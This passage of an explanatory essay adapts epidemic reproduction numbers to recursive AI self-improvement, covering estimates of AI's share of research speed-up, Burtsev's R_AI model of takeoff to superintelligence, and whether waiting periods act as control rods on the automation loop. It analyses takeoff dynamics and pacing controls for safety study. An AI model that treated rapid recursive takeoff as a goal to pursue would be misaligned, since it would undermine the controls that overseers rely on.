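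A simple model gives an idea of the difference. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, progress becomes 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast, and removing AI would slow it by 32%. If AI quadruples labour, removing it would slow progress by 53%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in a 2026 survey, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Even a 53% loss would fall just short of the 58% needed with a six-month interval, though it would exceed the 33% needed with a one-year interval.

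In an epidemic, each patient normally has one infector, so the local and imported shares add up to 100%. Research inputs multiply, so their contributions can overlap. Suppose AI doubles labour while the company doubles its computing power, and together these changes double the speed of progress. Removing only the first would slow progress by 32%, and removing only the second would slow it by 27%. Removing both would slow it by 50%, which is less than the 59% sum because the two effects overlap. That overlap depends on both changes, so how much of it to count as outside input is a matter of convention.

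METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic is causal, but it covers only the *increase* in speed. If a company used to make one unit of progress a month and now makes two, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI accounts for 0.8 of the two units, or 40%, plus whatever it already contributed to the first unit. Tadepalli argues that even the 80% is too high. When AI lets researchers try more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more computing power to test them, and part of the speed-up comes from those extra tests. If computing power grows in proportion to AI's boost to labour, the exponents imply that AI's share is 55% of METR's 80%, or 44% of the speed-up. If progress has doubled, that is 22% of current progress. AI's share would be larger if computing power became much more expensive as the company used more of it, because the company would then have added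 less.

If Anthropic's doubled pace means that efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, a six-month interval gives a naive R of 3.0. A share of 40% then gives an R of 1.2, and a share of 22% gives 0.66. Neither estimate is sound, because the formula requires steady growth and the pace had only just doubled. But the dispute about how to credit computing power is enough to change whether R is above or below one.

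### What feeds AI research from outside

The outside inputs have been growing about as fast as efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that leading AI companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, and that the world's supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. The computation used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

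If research inputs and efficiency both triple each year, the naive R of 1.73 is compatible with no reproduction at all. The growth in staff and chips could be determining how fast efficiency grows, just as imports determine how fast cases grow in the invented outbreak.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in AI capabilities came from better algorithms and not only from more computing power. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, he also said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure. Larger training runs are therefore a less important outside input than they seemed. But we can't infer from this how much of the algorithmic progress came from AI, because people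 and purchased chips also contribute to better algorithms. McCandlish still described computing power as an important foundation of AI research. Most of that computing power goes into experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

Some algorithmic gains also depend directly on larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that multiplies the efficiency of small runs by 1.1 and that of runs 100,000 times larger by 4. A company that adopts it and then buys more chips for larger runs will record growing algorithmic progress without discovering anything new. Davidson guesses that companies remeasure their progress every few months, so their figures include little of this effect. Davidson asks them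 to publish the data that would confirm this.

Better training data is another source of growth. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They tested only pretraining at a very small scale, so the split may differ for leading models. If it is similar, much of what researchers call algorithmic progress depends on whoever collects and filters the data, whether people, AI systems or both.

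Money is also partly inside the loop. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, 80,000 Hours describes a wider loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which make AI better still. It says leading companies' revenue is growing four- to fivefold a year. If chips bought with AI revenue count as offspring, s is smaller and R is larger, but the generation interval also has to include the time needed to earn the money and install the chips. For now, Cunningham and colleagues note, outside investment pays for most of what the companies spend. Even that money comes partly from the loop, because investors respond to model capabilities. Anyone reporting an R for AI research would have to say which inputs they counted as part of the loop.

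### A direct estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues avoid dividing past progress into shares. They estimate how strongly a gain in efficiency feeds back into further gains, in a model where research effort combines people, AI systems and computing power for experiments. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their model, this happens if

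return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

Each factor is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

The return to research tells us how much higher efficiency ends up if research effort is 1% higher. Suppose that 1% more effort raises the flow of new improvements by u%, and that 1% more efficiency raises it by v%. For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, the flow of improvements must grow as fast as efficiency does:

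u × (growth rate of effort) + v × (growth rate of efficiency) = growth rate of efficiency.

Rearranging shows that the return to research, u/(1 − v), equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

The estimate of how capability responds to efficiency comes from comparing models' ECI scores with the computation used to train them. Models trained with ten times as much computation score about 15 points higher. If capability is the exponential of the score, 1% more computation raises capability by about 6.5%. Cunningham and colleagues assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more computation.

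The remaining quantity, the response of research to capability, has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Because one ECI point is one unit of the logarithm of capability, the acceleration sustains itself if a one-point gain raises research productivity by at least 15%. At that threshold, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points, which raise research effort by about 1%, and the extra effort eventually raises efficiency by another 1%.

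They estimate the actual response by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, while Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold gain in 2026. Spread over 16 points, that gain is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. A 1% gain in efficiency would then lead to a further gain of 0.56%.

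The table shows how the threshold changes with the assumed growth rates. All the inputs are weak. The fivefold growth in effort is an invented figure, and the other values come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in research effort per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
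| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.10 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.68 | 23% |

If efficiency really grows tenfold a year, the estimated 9% is already above the threshold. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and there are signs that effort is growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

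The 9% is just as uncertain. It is based on employees' self-reports about Claude Mythos Preview, which is not the model that supplied the 16 points. It also depends on research effort rising as much as people's productivity, although research needs chips too. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, 9% becomes about 5%. A separate METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point before that adjustment.

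On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the response has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 17%, above the central threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also cite its report that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But when METR researchers paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found cheap improvements at first, then the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the returns to human work.

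In a METR note, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Why the loop's strength is not R

Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56 describes what would happen if the outside inputs stopped growing but stayed in place, with the same researchers still working on the same number of chips. It is not a reproduction number, because R describes what would happen with no outside input at all, as when the health office closed the border.

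Progress therefore doesn't die out below their threshold. Suppose the outside inputs are constant and efficiency grows at an annual rate equal to its square root, which corresponds to a strength of 0.5. Starting from 1, efficiency reaches 4 after two years, 9 after four and 16 after six. The percentage growth rate keeps falling, but efficiency still rises by more each year than it did the year before. In a closed epidemic with an R of 0.5, each generation would be half the size of the one before.

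An R above one doesn't guarantee acceleration either. An epidemic with an R of 2 and fixed generation intervals grows at a constant exponential rate, so it sustains its own growth but fails the test for acceleration. Because the test doesn't include a generation interval, it can indicate whether progress would speed up, but not whether this would take months or decades.

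## A proposed reproduction number for AI research

In September 2026, Burtsev proposed a reproduction number for AI research that does have a generation interval. Its individual is a small lead, the amount by which a laboratory's AI is better than it would have been without some extra improvement. The number, R_AI, is above one if such a lead tends to grow and below one if it tends to fade.

### Two effects of one improvement

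Burtsev measures capability, x, on a scale from 0, for today's AI, to 1, the most that the current approach to AI research can achieve. The speed of progress, v, is how much x rises per year. Each improvement uses up one of the easier discoveries, which slows later progress, but it also makes AI a better researcher, which speeds later progress up. Four quantities describe these effects:

- **Hardening**, σ, is the proportional fall in speed per unit of capability gained, because the remaining problems are harder.
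- **Recursive gain**, a, is the proportional rise in speed per unit of capability gained, if the whole benefit reached later research.
- **Operational closure**, χ, is the fraction of that benefit that actually gets through testing, training and deployment into later systems.
- **Delay**, τ, is the time this takes.

Suppose that σ is 2, a is 6 and χ is 0.5, and that capability rises by 0.01. Harder problems then cut the speed by about 2%. Better AI could raise it by 6%, but only half of that gets through, so the rise is 3%. The reproduction number is the ratio of the two effects:

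R_AI = χa/σ = 1.5.

(One line of the paper's conclusion prints the formula as χ/aσ. This is a misprint, since stronger feedback would then lower R_AI.)

Money, chips and staff from outside the loop enter through a separate factor, the baseline productivity of research. Doubling this factor doubles v but leaves R_AI unchanged.

### The Euler–Lotka equation for a lead

A laboratory with a small lead works on harder problems than it otherwise would, so it advances more slowly and the lead shrinks at a rate of vσ. Meanwhile, the lead it had τ years ago is now speeding up its research. If δ(t) is the size of the lead, then

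dδ/dt = −vσ δ(t) + vaχ δ(t − τ).

We can treat the lead as a population of tiny, equal pieces. Each piece has a constant chance vσ per year of disappearing, so it lasts 1/(vσ) years on average. While it lasts, it produces vaχ new pieces per year, each of which arrives after a delay of τ. Over its life it produces, on average, vaχ/(vσ) = χa/σ new pieces, which is R_AI.

The generation interval is therefore a fixed delay τ plus an exponentially distributed time with mean 1/(vσ). A disease would have the same distribution if everyone had a latent period of exactly τ and then a constant daily chance of recovery. Writing u for the age of a piece, since a already stands for the recursive gain, the distribution is

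g(u) = vσ e^(−vσ(u − τ)) for u > τ, and zero before that.

Let λ be the growth rate of the lead. The fixed delay contributes a discount factor of e^(−λτ) and the exponential time contributes vσ/(vσ + λ), so the Euler–Lotka equation is

1/R_AI = e^(−λτ) × vσ/(vσ + λ).

Rearranging gives the equation that determines λ in Burtsev's model:

λ + vσ = vσ R_AI e^(−λτ).

With no delay, this becomes λ = vσ(R_AI − 1), the formula for exponentially distributed intervals. When progress is very fast, the exponential part of the interval shrinks toward zero and λ approaches (ln R_AI)/τ, the formula for equal intervals.

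Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, found the same limit in a separate model of automated research. In their model, the logarithm of software quality corresponds to x, and new software takes a fixed time to deploy. With a reproduction number of 1.39 and a three-month delay, the *logarithm* of quality eventually doubles every 6.4 months. Quality is then squared in that time, much as capability was squared every year in the earlier example with a fixed generation interval. This is the doubly exponential growth that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* places between ordinary exponential growth and a singularity. Li and colleagues proved their result for the whole path of growth, whereas Burtsev's equation holds only for small leads over short periods.

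### Above the threshold but hard to see

Burtsev's main scenarios start with a speed of 1/24 per year, a hardening of 2 and a delay of half a year. With an R_AI of 1.5, λ is about 0.039 per year, so a lead takes nearly 18 years to double. The loop is well above the threshold, but an observer would see almost no effect over a year or two.

The half-year delay contributes little to the slow growth. It makes up only half a year of the 12.5-year mean generation interval, and the other 12 years are the average life of a piece of the lead. Removing the delay would shorten the doubling time only to 16.6 years. The delay matters much more at higher speeds, as the table shows for the same R_AI, hardening and delay.

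| Speed of progress, v (per year) | Mean generation interval | Growth rate of a lead, λ (per year) | Doubling time of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.042 | 12.5 years | 0.039 | 18 years |
| 0.42 | 1.7 years | 0.26 | 2.6 years |
| 4.2 | 0.62 years | 0.66 | 1.1 years |
| no limit | 0.5 years | 0.81 | 0.85 years |

If extra money or staff made research ten times as productive, a laboratory would move from the first row to the second. Leads would then grow almost seven times as fast, but R_AI would not change.

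The example from Li and colleagues starts much faster, with software quality initially doubling about every 4.5 months. Its reproduction number is a little lower, at 1.39, but without a delay a lead would initially double in just under a year. Using a version with random discoveries and no delay, they also calculated how soon an ideal observer could tell accelerating progress from steady progress. This observer sees every improvement, knows the initial rate and the size of the possible acceleration, and accepts a 5% chance of error. If each improvement raises quality by 1%, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before the model's singularity. If each improvement doubles quality, the observer needs only nine, but these take 17.3 months on average and leave less than two months. Real observers have only model releases and incomplete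 records, so they would need longer.

### A growing lead is not a rising trend

The growth rate λ in Burtsev's equation is different from the growth rate of capability. Without feedback, R_AI is zero, but capability still rises because people keep doing research. Using a benchmark trend as λ in that case would wrongly give a reproduction number above one.

When outside inputs are constant, λ corresponds to the growth rate of the *speed* of progress. If two identical laboratories share nothing and one starts six months earlier, the second follows the same path six months behind, as long as outside conditions stay the same. The gap in capability is then always half a year's progress, so it widens only if progress speeds up and narrows only if progress slows down.

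When those inputs change and there is no delay, the two contributions add:

growth rate of v = growth rate of baseline productivity + vσ(R_AI − 1).

The ECI has been rising by a fairly steady 14 points a year. If outside inputs had been constant, steady progress would imply an R_AI of exactly one, however fast the progress. But staff and chips have grown quickly. Suppose they tripled baseline productivity every year, a growth rate of 1.10. For the speed to stay constant, the other term must be −1.10, so R_AI is below one. It would be about 0.5 if σ were 0.16 per ECI point, and about 0.2 if σ were 0.10. Nobody has measured σ on this scale, and tripling the inputs may not triple productivity. Even so, the calculation differs sharply from the naive one, in which faster growth always means a higher R.

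### Four scenarios

Burtsev simulated four strengths of feedback. In all four, σ = 2/(1 − x), so problems get harder as AI nears the limit of the current approach. Operational closure, χ, starts at 0.5 and rises towards one along an S-shaped curve. For illustration, Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, at x = 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds people, at x = 0.8.

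The starting and peak values of R_AI in the table follow from these formulas, and the dates are Burtsev's.

| Scenario | a | R_AI at start | Peak R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
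| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Feedback can matter a great deal even when R_AI is below the threshold. In the smooth scaling scenario, R_AI never exceeds 0.18, but ASI arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback.

In the weakly supercritical scenario, R_AI is above one only from about year three to year eight. A small lead grows by less than 2% in that time. The speed of progress stays between about 0.036 and 0.042 per year until AGI, so a chart of capability would look almost straight. Feedback still brings AGI forward by 11 years, because without it the speed would have fallen by three quarters by the time AI reached that level.

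The transient takeoff scenario begins with the values in the worked example, where a lead takes 18 years to double. This doubling time applies only at the start. Feedback then strengthens and progress speeds up, so AGI arrives after 8.4 years.

In the rapid transition scenario, ASI comes 0.45 years after AGI, which is less than the half-year delay. None of the improvements made after AGI have time to feed back into research before ASI arrives, so the final burst comes entirely from improvements made by less capable systems.

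R_AI eventually falls below one in every scenario, because σ grows without bound as x approaches its limit of 1. Burtsev notes that a scientific breakthrough could move that limit and start another period of amplification. For example, if a is 3, R_AI is about 0.75 when AI reaches AGI. If a breakthrough then raised the limit from 1 to 1.5, σ would halve and R_AI would rise to about 1.5.

The dates depend on the baseline without feedback, which Burtsev set so that AGI arrives in 2050, drawing on two surveys. In the larger one, conducted in 2023, the combined estimate from 2,778 AI researchers was a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. In the other, the median AGI date among 205 experts was 2050, and the middle half of answers ran from 2039 to 2065. The experts may already have allowed for AI's help with research. If so, the baseline includes some of the feedback that the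 scenarios add again, which makes their dates too early. Burtsev presents the dates as illustrations, not forecasts.

### Several laboratories

An improvement at one laboratory can also help others, through publications, released models or staff who change jobs. Burtsev describes this with a matrix, K, whose diagonal entries are the laboratories' own reproduction numbers. The other entries show how much a lead at one laboratory adds to leads elsewhere. The reproduction number of the whole network is the largest eigenvalue of K, the factor by which leads across all the laboratories eventually multiply each generation.

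Suppose there are two identical laboratories, and each unit of lead at one produces 0.7 units of further lead there and 0.4 units at the other. Each laboratory alone has an R_AI of 0.7, so its leads fade, but the pair has an R_AI of 1.1. A regulator who examined each laboratory separately would find both below the threshold of 1 and miss the growth across the pair.

Burtsev compared three networks, all based on the weakly supercritical scenario.

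| Network | Research effort | Delay (years) | Years to first AGI | Years to first ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

Among the closed laboratories, the leader starts with an R_AI of exactly one, the other two are below one, and they share little with each other. In the open ecosystem, each of the three laboratories is below one, but they share so much that the transition from AGI to ASI is the shortest of the three scenarios, even with the least research effort. The competing blocs of countries also each start below one, but reach about 1.15 as a network. They get to AGI first because they put in the most effort, but then take longer than the open ecosystem to reach ASI.

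These results show that sharing *can* push a network over the threshold, but not how much openness speeds up AI in practice, because the effort, the delay and the matrix all differ between networks, and Burtsev chose every value. Adding up the transfers also assumes that the laboratories make different improvements. If two laboratories independently find the same training method, neither gains from the other's discovery.

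Hardware can delay progress without changing R_AI. Burtsev considered a case in which ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and the supply grows at 0.25 per year, or about 28% annually. If the world has twice the computing power AGI needs when AGI arrives, the supply takes another 15.6 years to reach what ASI needs, while software alone would take 11.8 years in the weakly supercritical scenario. If the supply instead grew 3.3-fold annually, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for AI chips, it would take 3.3 years, and hardware would not be the bottleneck.

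### The scale still matters

R_AI avoids several problems of the naive calculation. It defines an individual with a lifespan and offspring, and it separates outside input from feedback. It also doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of the capability scale. If Burtsev had measured x from 0 to 100, a and σ would both be 100 times smaller, so their ratio would be the same.

Bending the scale does change R_AI, however. Take the start of the weakly supercritical scenario, where χa is 1.5, σ is 2 and R_AI is 0.75. Now measure capability by e^x instead of x. Equal steps in x become larger and larger steps in e^x, which offsets part of the hardening. Ignoring the delay, the new reproduction number is

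1.5/(2 − 1) = 1.5.

The same laboratory on the same day is below the threshold on one scale and above it on the other. A lead can shrink in x while growing in e^x, just as a runner's lead can grow in metres while shrinking as a percentage of the distance covered. R_AI therefore also depends on the choice between the ECI and its exponential.

A single scale of capability may also be inadequate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow kind has to improve for the loop to sustain itself. AI might become extremely good at making training cheaper while its other abilities lag behind, for instance because companies lack the data to train them. R_AI could then be well above one in a laboratory whose AI was getting little better at medicine or management. Burtsev's model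 can't represent this case, because the same x drives research and determines when AGI and ASI arrive.

### How long the calculation stays valid

The Euler–Lotka equation requires steady growth over the relevant generation intervals. In the worked example the mean interval is 12.5 years, but in the scenario that starts from those values, AI passes AGI after 8.4 years and ASI after 11.1. Speed, hardening and operational closure all change substantially within one average generation. R_AI can still indicate whether feedback outweighs hardening at a given moment, but λ is a poor guide to the following decade.

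Burtsev also keeps the delay fixed within each scenario, which hardly matters at today's assumed speed but could matter a lot in a rapid transition if AI shortened the delay.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has measured the parameters. Burtsev states that existing evidence does not separately identify recursive gain, operational closure or hardening, and the values used were chosen to produce different kinds of behaviour. For example, operational closure starts at 0.5 because Burtsev defined today's capability as x = 0, where the S-shaped curve equals 0.5.

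METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic is evidence about the product χa but not about σ, the other half of the ratio. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives a reason for caution about the estimate: Anthropic commissioned the assessment, which came out shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

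Other models have the same form if x is the logarithm of efficiency, so they provide two rough figures for R_AI. One is the feedback strength of 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues, which implies that a proportional lead in efficiency fades, although it isn't a reproduction number for progress itself. The other is the 1.39 used by Li and colleagues, which comes from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues. It applies to research that AI has fully automated, without limits on computing power or data. Both figures could be right, since they describe different situations. R_AI would then rise above one as AI took over more of the research, but neither figure is precise enough to show when.

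## What can be decided without knowing the reproduction number

Nobody has a reliable R for AI research, and health officials often lack one in the first weeks of an outbreak. Some decisions need only the growth rate, r. Growing by a factor F takes (ln F)/r, so a region with 100 patients in hospital, beds for 800 and a doubling time of six days will run out of beds in 18 days. The growth rate also shows whether a measure is working. If the doubling time goes from six days to twelve after schools close, and nothing else has changed, closing them helped. But officials need R to work out what share of transmission they still have to prevent.

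### Speed and strength

For some control measures, r alone is enough to tell whether they will stop an epidemic. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, distinguish two ways to quantify a measure's effect. If a measure divides transmission by the same factor θ however long someone has been infected, as masks might, θ is its **strength**. R becomes R/θ, so growth stops once θ reaches R. If a measure removes infected people at a constant rate φ per day, as in the earlier example of random isolation, φ is its **speed**, and growth stops once φ reaches r.

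Most real measures do neither exactly. For these, strength is R before the measure divided by R after it, and speed is r before the measure minus r after it. The two tests always agree, so the choice between them depends on which numbers are easier to find.

Dushoff and Park's main example is HIV in South Africa, which grew at about 0.452 per year in the 1990s. Some transmission happens in the first few months of infection and the rest over many years, but the early share is uncertain. In their model, early transmissions happen three months after infection on average, and late ones after ten years. The table uses this model to compare condoms, which Dushoff and Park assume prevent 75% of transmission, with a simplified treatment programme. People in the programme start effective treatment at a constant rate of 0.5 per year, so they wait two years on average.

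| Early share of transmission | R with no measures | R with condoms | R with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| 23% | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

Condoms have a strength of 4, so they stop the epidemic only if R is below 4, which requires an early share above about 19%. Treatment stops it in every row because its speed, 0.5, is above the epidemic's growth rate, 0.452. Officials could know that treatment would work without knowing the early share or R.

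A real programme can't treat people at a constant rate from the moment of infection. In Dushoff and Park's more realistic version, the rate starts at zero, rises to nearly 2 per year, and later falls because some people avoid testing and some treatments fail. The programme's effective speed still changes little with the early share. This helps explain the surprising finding, from Eaton and Hallett's detailed 2014 HIV model, that the early share had little effect on how well treatment worked.

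The distinction also helps with transmission of COVID-19 before symptoms, which many people expected to make control harder. For a given doubling time, more early transmission means a smaller R, so a lockdown that affects everyone equally can stop the epidemic growing by preventing a smaller share of transmission. Contact tracing that finds people soon after infection also becomes more effective, but isolating people once they feel ill becomes less effective because more of their transmission has already happened.

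### Reporting r or R during COVID-19

During the pandemic, R got most of the attention. In *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*, Pellis, Birrell and colleagues suggest that R is easier to interpret than a growth rate, and that scientists tend to treat R₀ as the main result of an early study. Dushoff and Park note that only one of the seven early preprints on Wuhan reported a doubling time.

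Most objections to relying on R concern its hidden assumptions. In *Reproduction ratio and growth rates*, Aguiar, Bidaurrazaga Van-Dierdonck and Stollenwerk (2020) warned from their experience of modelling the epidemic for the Basque Country that R depends heavily on the recovery period a model assumes, whereas the growth rate follows directly from the data. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* adds that R has several definitions and that estimates vary with the statistical method and the type of data.

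Estimating r requires choices too, because daily case counts are noisy and epidemiologists have to smooth them before measuring their growth. Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, point out that calculating R also smooths the counts, because the denominator in the formula for R(t) is an average of past cases weighted by the generation-interval distribution g. R is more informative if g is right, since r can be calculated from R, but r is safer if g is wrong. In a simulated Ebola epidemic, they assumed a mean generation interval 33% shorter than the true one. This changed the estimates of R, but the growth rates calculated from those estimates stayed mostly the same.

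They recommend publishing both numbers alongside the current number of cases. An R of one means an epidemic is stable, which could be acceptable at ten cases a day and disastrous at ten thousand.

### A statistic that needs no generation intervals

Parag, Cowling and Lambert (2023), in *Angular reproduction numbers improve estimates of transmissibility*, offer a compromise, which they first circulated as a preprint in 2022. Their **angular reproduction number**, Ω, replaces the denominator of R(t) with one that doesn't use g:

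Ω = new infections today / M,

where M is the root mean square of daily infections over a window of the past δ days. To calculate M, square each day's count, average the squares and take the square root. If the last three days had 100, 120 and 140 infections, M is 121, and 150 infections today give an Ω of 1.24. (Three days is too short for real use. Parag and colleagues suggest about twice the mean generation interval.)

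During steady exponential growth,

Ω² = 2δr / (1 − e^(−2δr)).

Ω is above one whenever r is positive, because x is larger than 1 − e^(−x) for any positive x. Since r is positive only when R is above one, an Ω above one implies an R above one. For a given window, faster growth always means a higher Ω, but not always a higher R. If all generation intervals are the same length, and that length shortens from six days to four while R falls from 2 to 1.7, growth speeds up from 0.116 to 0.133 per day and Ω rises.

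The proof assumes steady growth. Suppose cases have been doubling every six days, every generation interval is two days, and R suddenly drops to 0.9. With a 12-day window, Ω is still 1.23 on the day of the drop, because that day's cases far outnumber those from early in the window.

Ω also doesn't show how many people each case infects. The four diseases that doubled every six days had R values from 1.41 to 8, but with a 12-day window all four have an Ω of 1.72. Parag and colleagues suggest that 1 − 1/Ω can approximate the share of people who must be immune to stop an epidemic. For these diseases it gives 42% every time, while the correct shares range from 29% to 88%. A 20-day window would raise Ω to 2.16 and the estimated share to 54%. Ω is therefore best used to follow one epidemic over time, or to compare several using the same window.

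Ω did well at the first of these tasks on COVID-19 data from China in early 2020, when serial intervals were shortening. It behaved much like an estimate of R that used updated intervals, and both seemed less biased than an estimate that used fixed ones. But good information about the intervals can help. Choo, Parag and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring real-time disease transmissibility with temperature-dependent generation intervals*, simulated 72 outbreaks of dengue, which has shorter intervals in warm weather. In 54 of them, an estimate of R that accounted for temperature was the best of three methods, including Ω, at telling whether the true R was above one. The simulations used the same link between temperature and intervals as that method, which gave it an advantage.

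Ω wouldn't show whether AI research sustains itself, because outside inputs can push it above one just as they do the naive R.

### A wait in every cycle

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, a measure that acts on the generation interval. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving capabilities. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

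A wait delays the further gains that each gain leads to. If their number stays the same, R doesn't change, whereas a reactor's control rod lowers the multiplication factor k by absorbing neutrons. When all generation intervals have length T, the growth rate is (ln R)/T, and a wait of length w reduces it to (ln R)/(T + w). The proportional reduction is w/(T + w), whatever the value of R.

| Cycle length before the wait | Fall in growth rate, 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
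|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 50% | 81% | 87% |
| 2 months | 19% | 50% | 60% |
| 6 months | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 1 year | 4% | 14% | 20% |

By Dushoff and Park's definitions, the wait has a strength of one, the same as doing nothing. It has some speed, but never enough to stop growth if R is above one. Stopping growth would require reducing how much AI contributes to later research, and the reduction needed depends on R.

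The percentages in the table assume a closed loop. If R is below one, steadily growing outside inputs set the growth rate, as imported cases do in an epidemic, and a wait doesn't change it. For example, if progress triples every year, the cycle is six months and AI causes half of all progress, R is 0.87. A permanent 14-day wait would then make monthly progress about 4% lower but leave it growing as fast as before, which is equivalent to a single delay of about two weeks. So we can calculate how much a wait slows a self-sustaining loop without knowing R, but we need to know whether R is above one to tell if the slowdown would last.

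The size of the effect also depends on how much of the interval comes from the model-building cycle. Burtsev's R_AI doesn't contain the delay τ, so a wait doesn't change it either. With an R_AI of 1.5 and his other starting values, the mean generation interval is 12.5 years, and adding 14 days would slow the growth of a lead by less than 1%. The reduction approaches 7% only when research is so fast that the half-year delay makes up nearly the whole interval.

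A wait also doesn't stop research. Gould and Bostock added one to the latest takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait postponed it by 126 days. Each delay is only two to three times as long as the wait itself, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

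Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait wholly inadequate, and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Shorter cycles wouldn't change that total, but the waits would then reduce growth by a larger percentage.

### A single delay

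Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve security and alignment. A single delay postpones later progress but does not change R or the growth rate afterwards.

Suppose that capability doubles once per six-month cycle, and that a single six-week delay stops all progress while it lasts. An eightfold improvement takes three cycles, so the delay would postpone it by 42 days, as would a 14-day wait in each cycle. A 64-fold improvement takes six cycles, so the waits would postpone it by 84 days, but the single delay would still postpone it by only 42.

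The real delay probably had a much smaller effect, because it applied only to pretraining. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a company can lose much of its lead to a delay that hardly changes when the first dangerous system appears.

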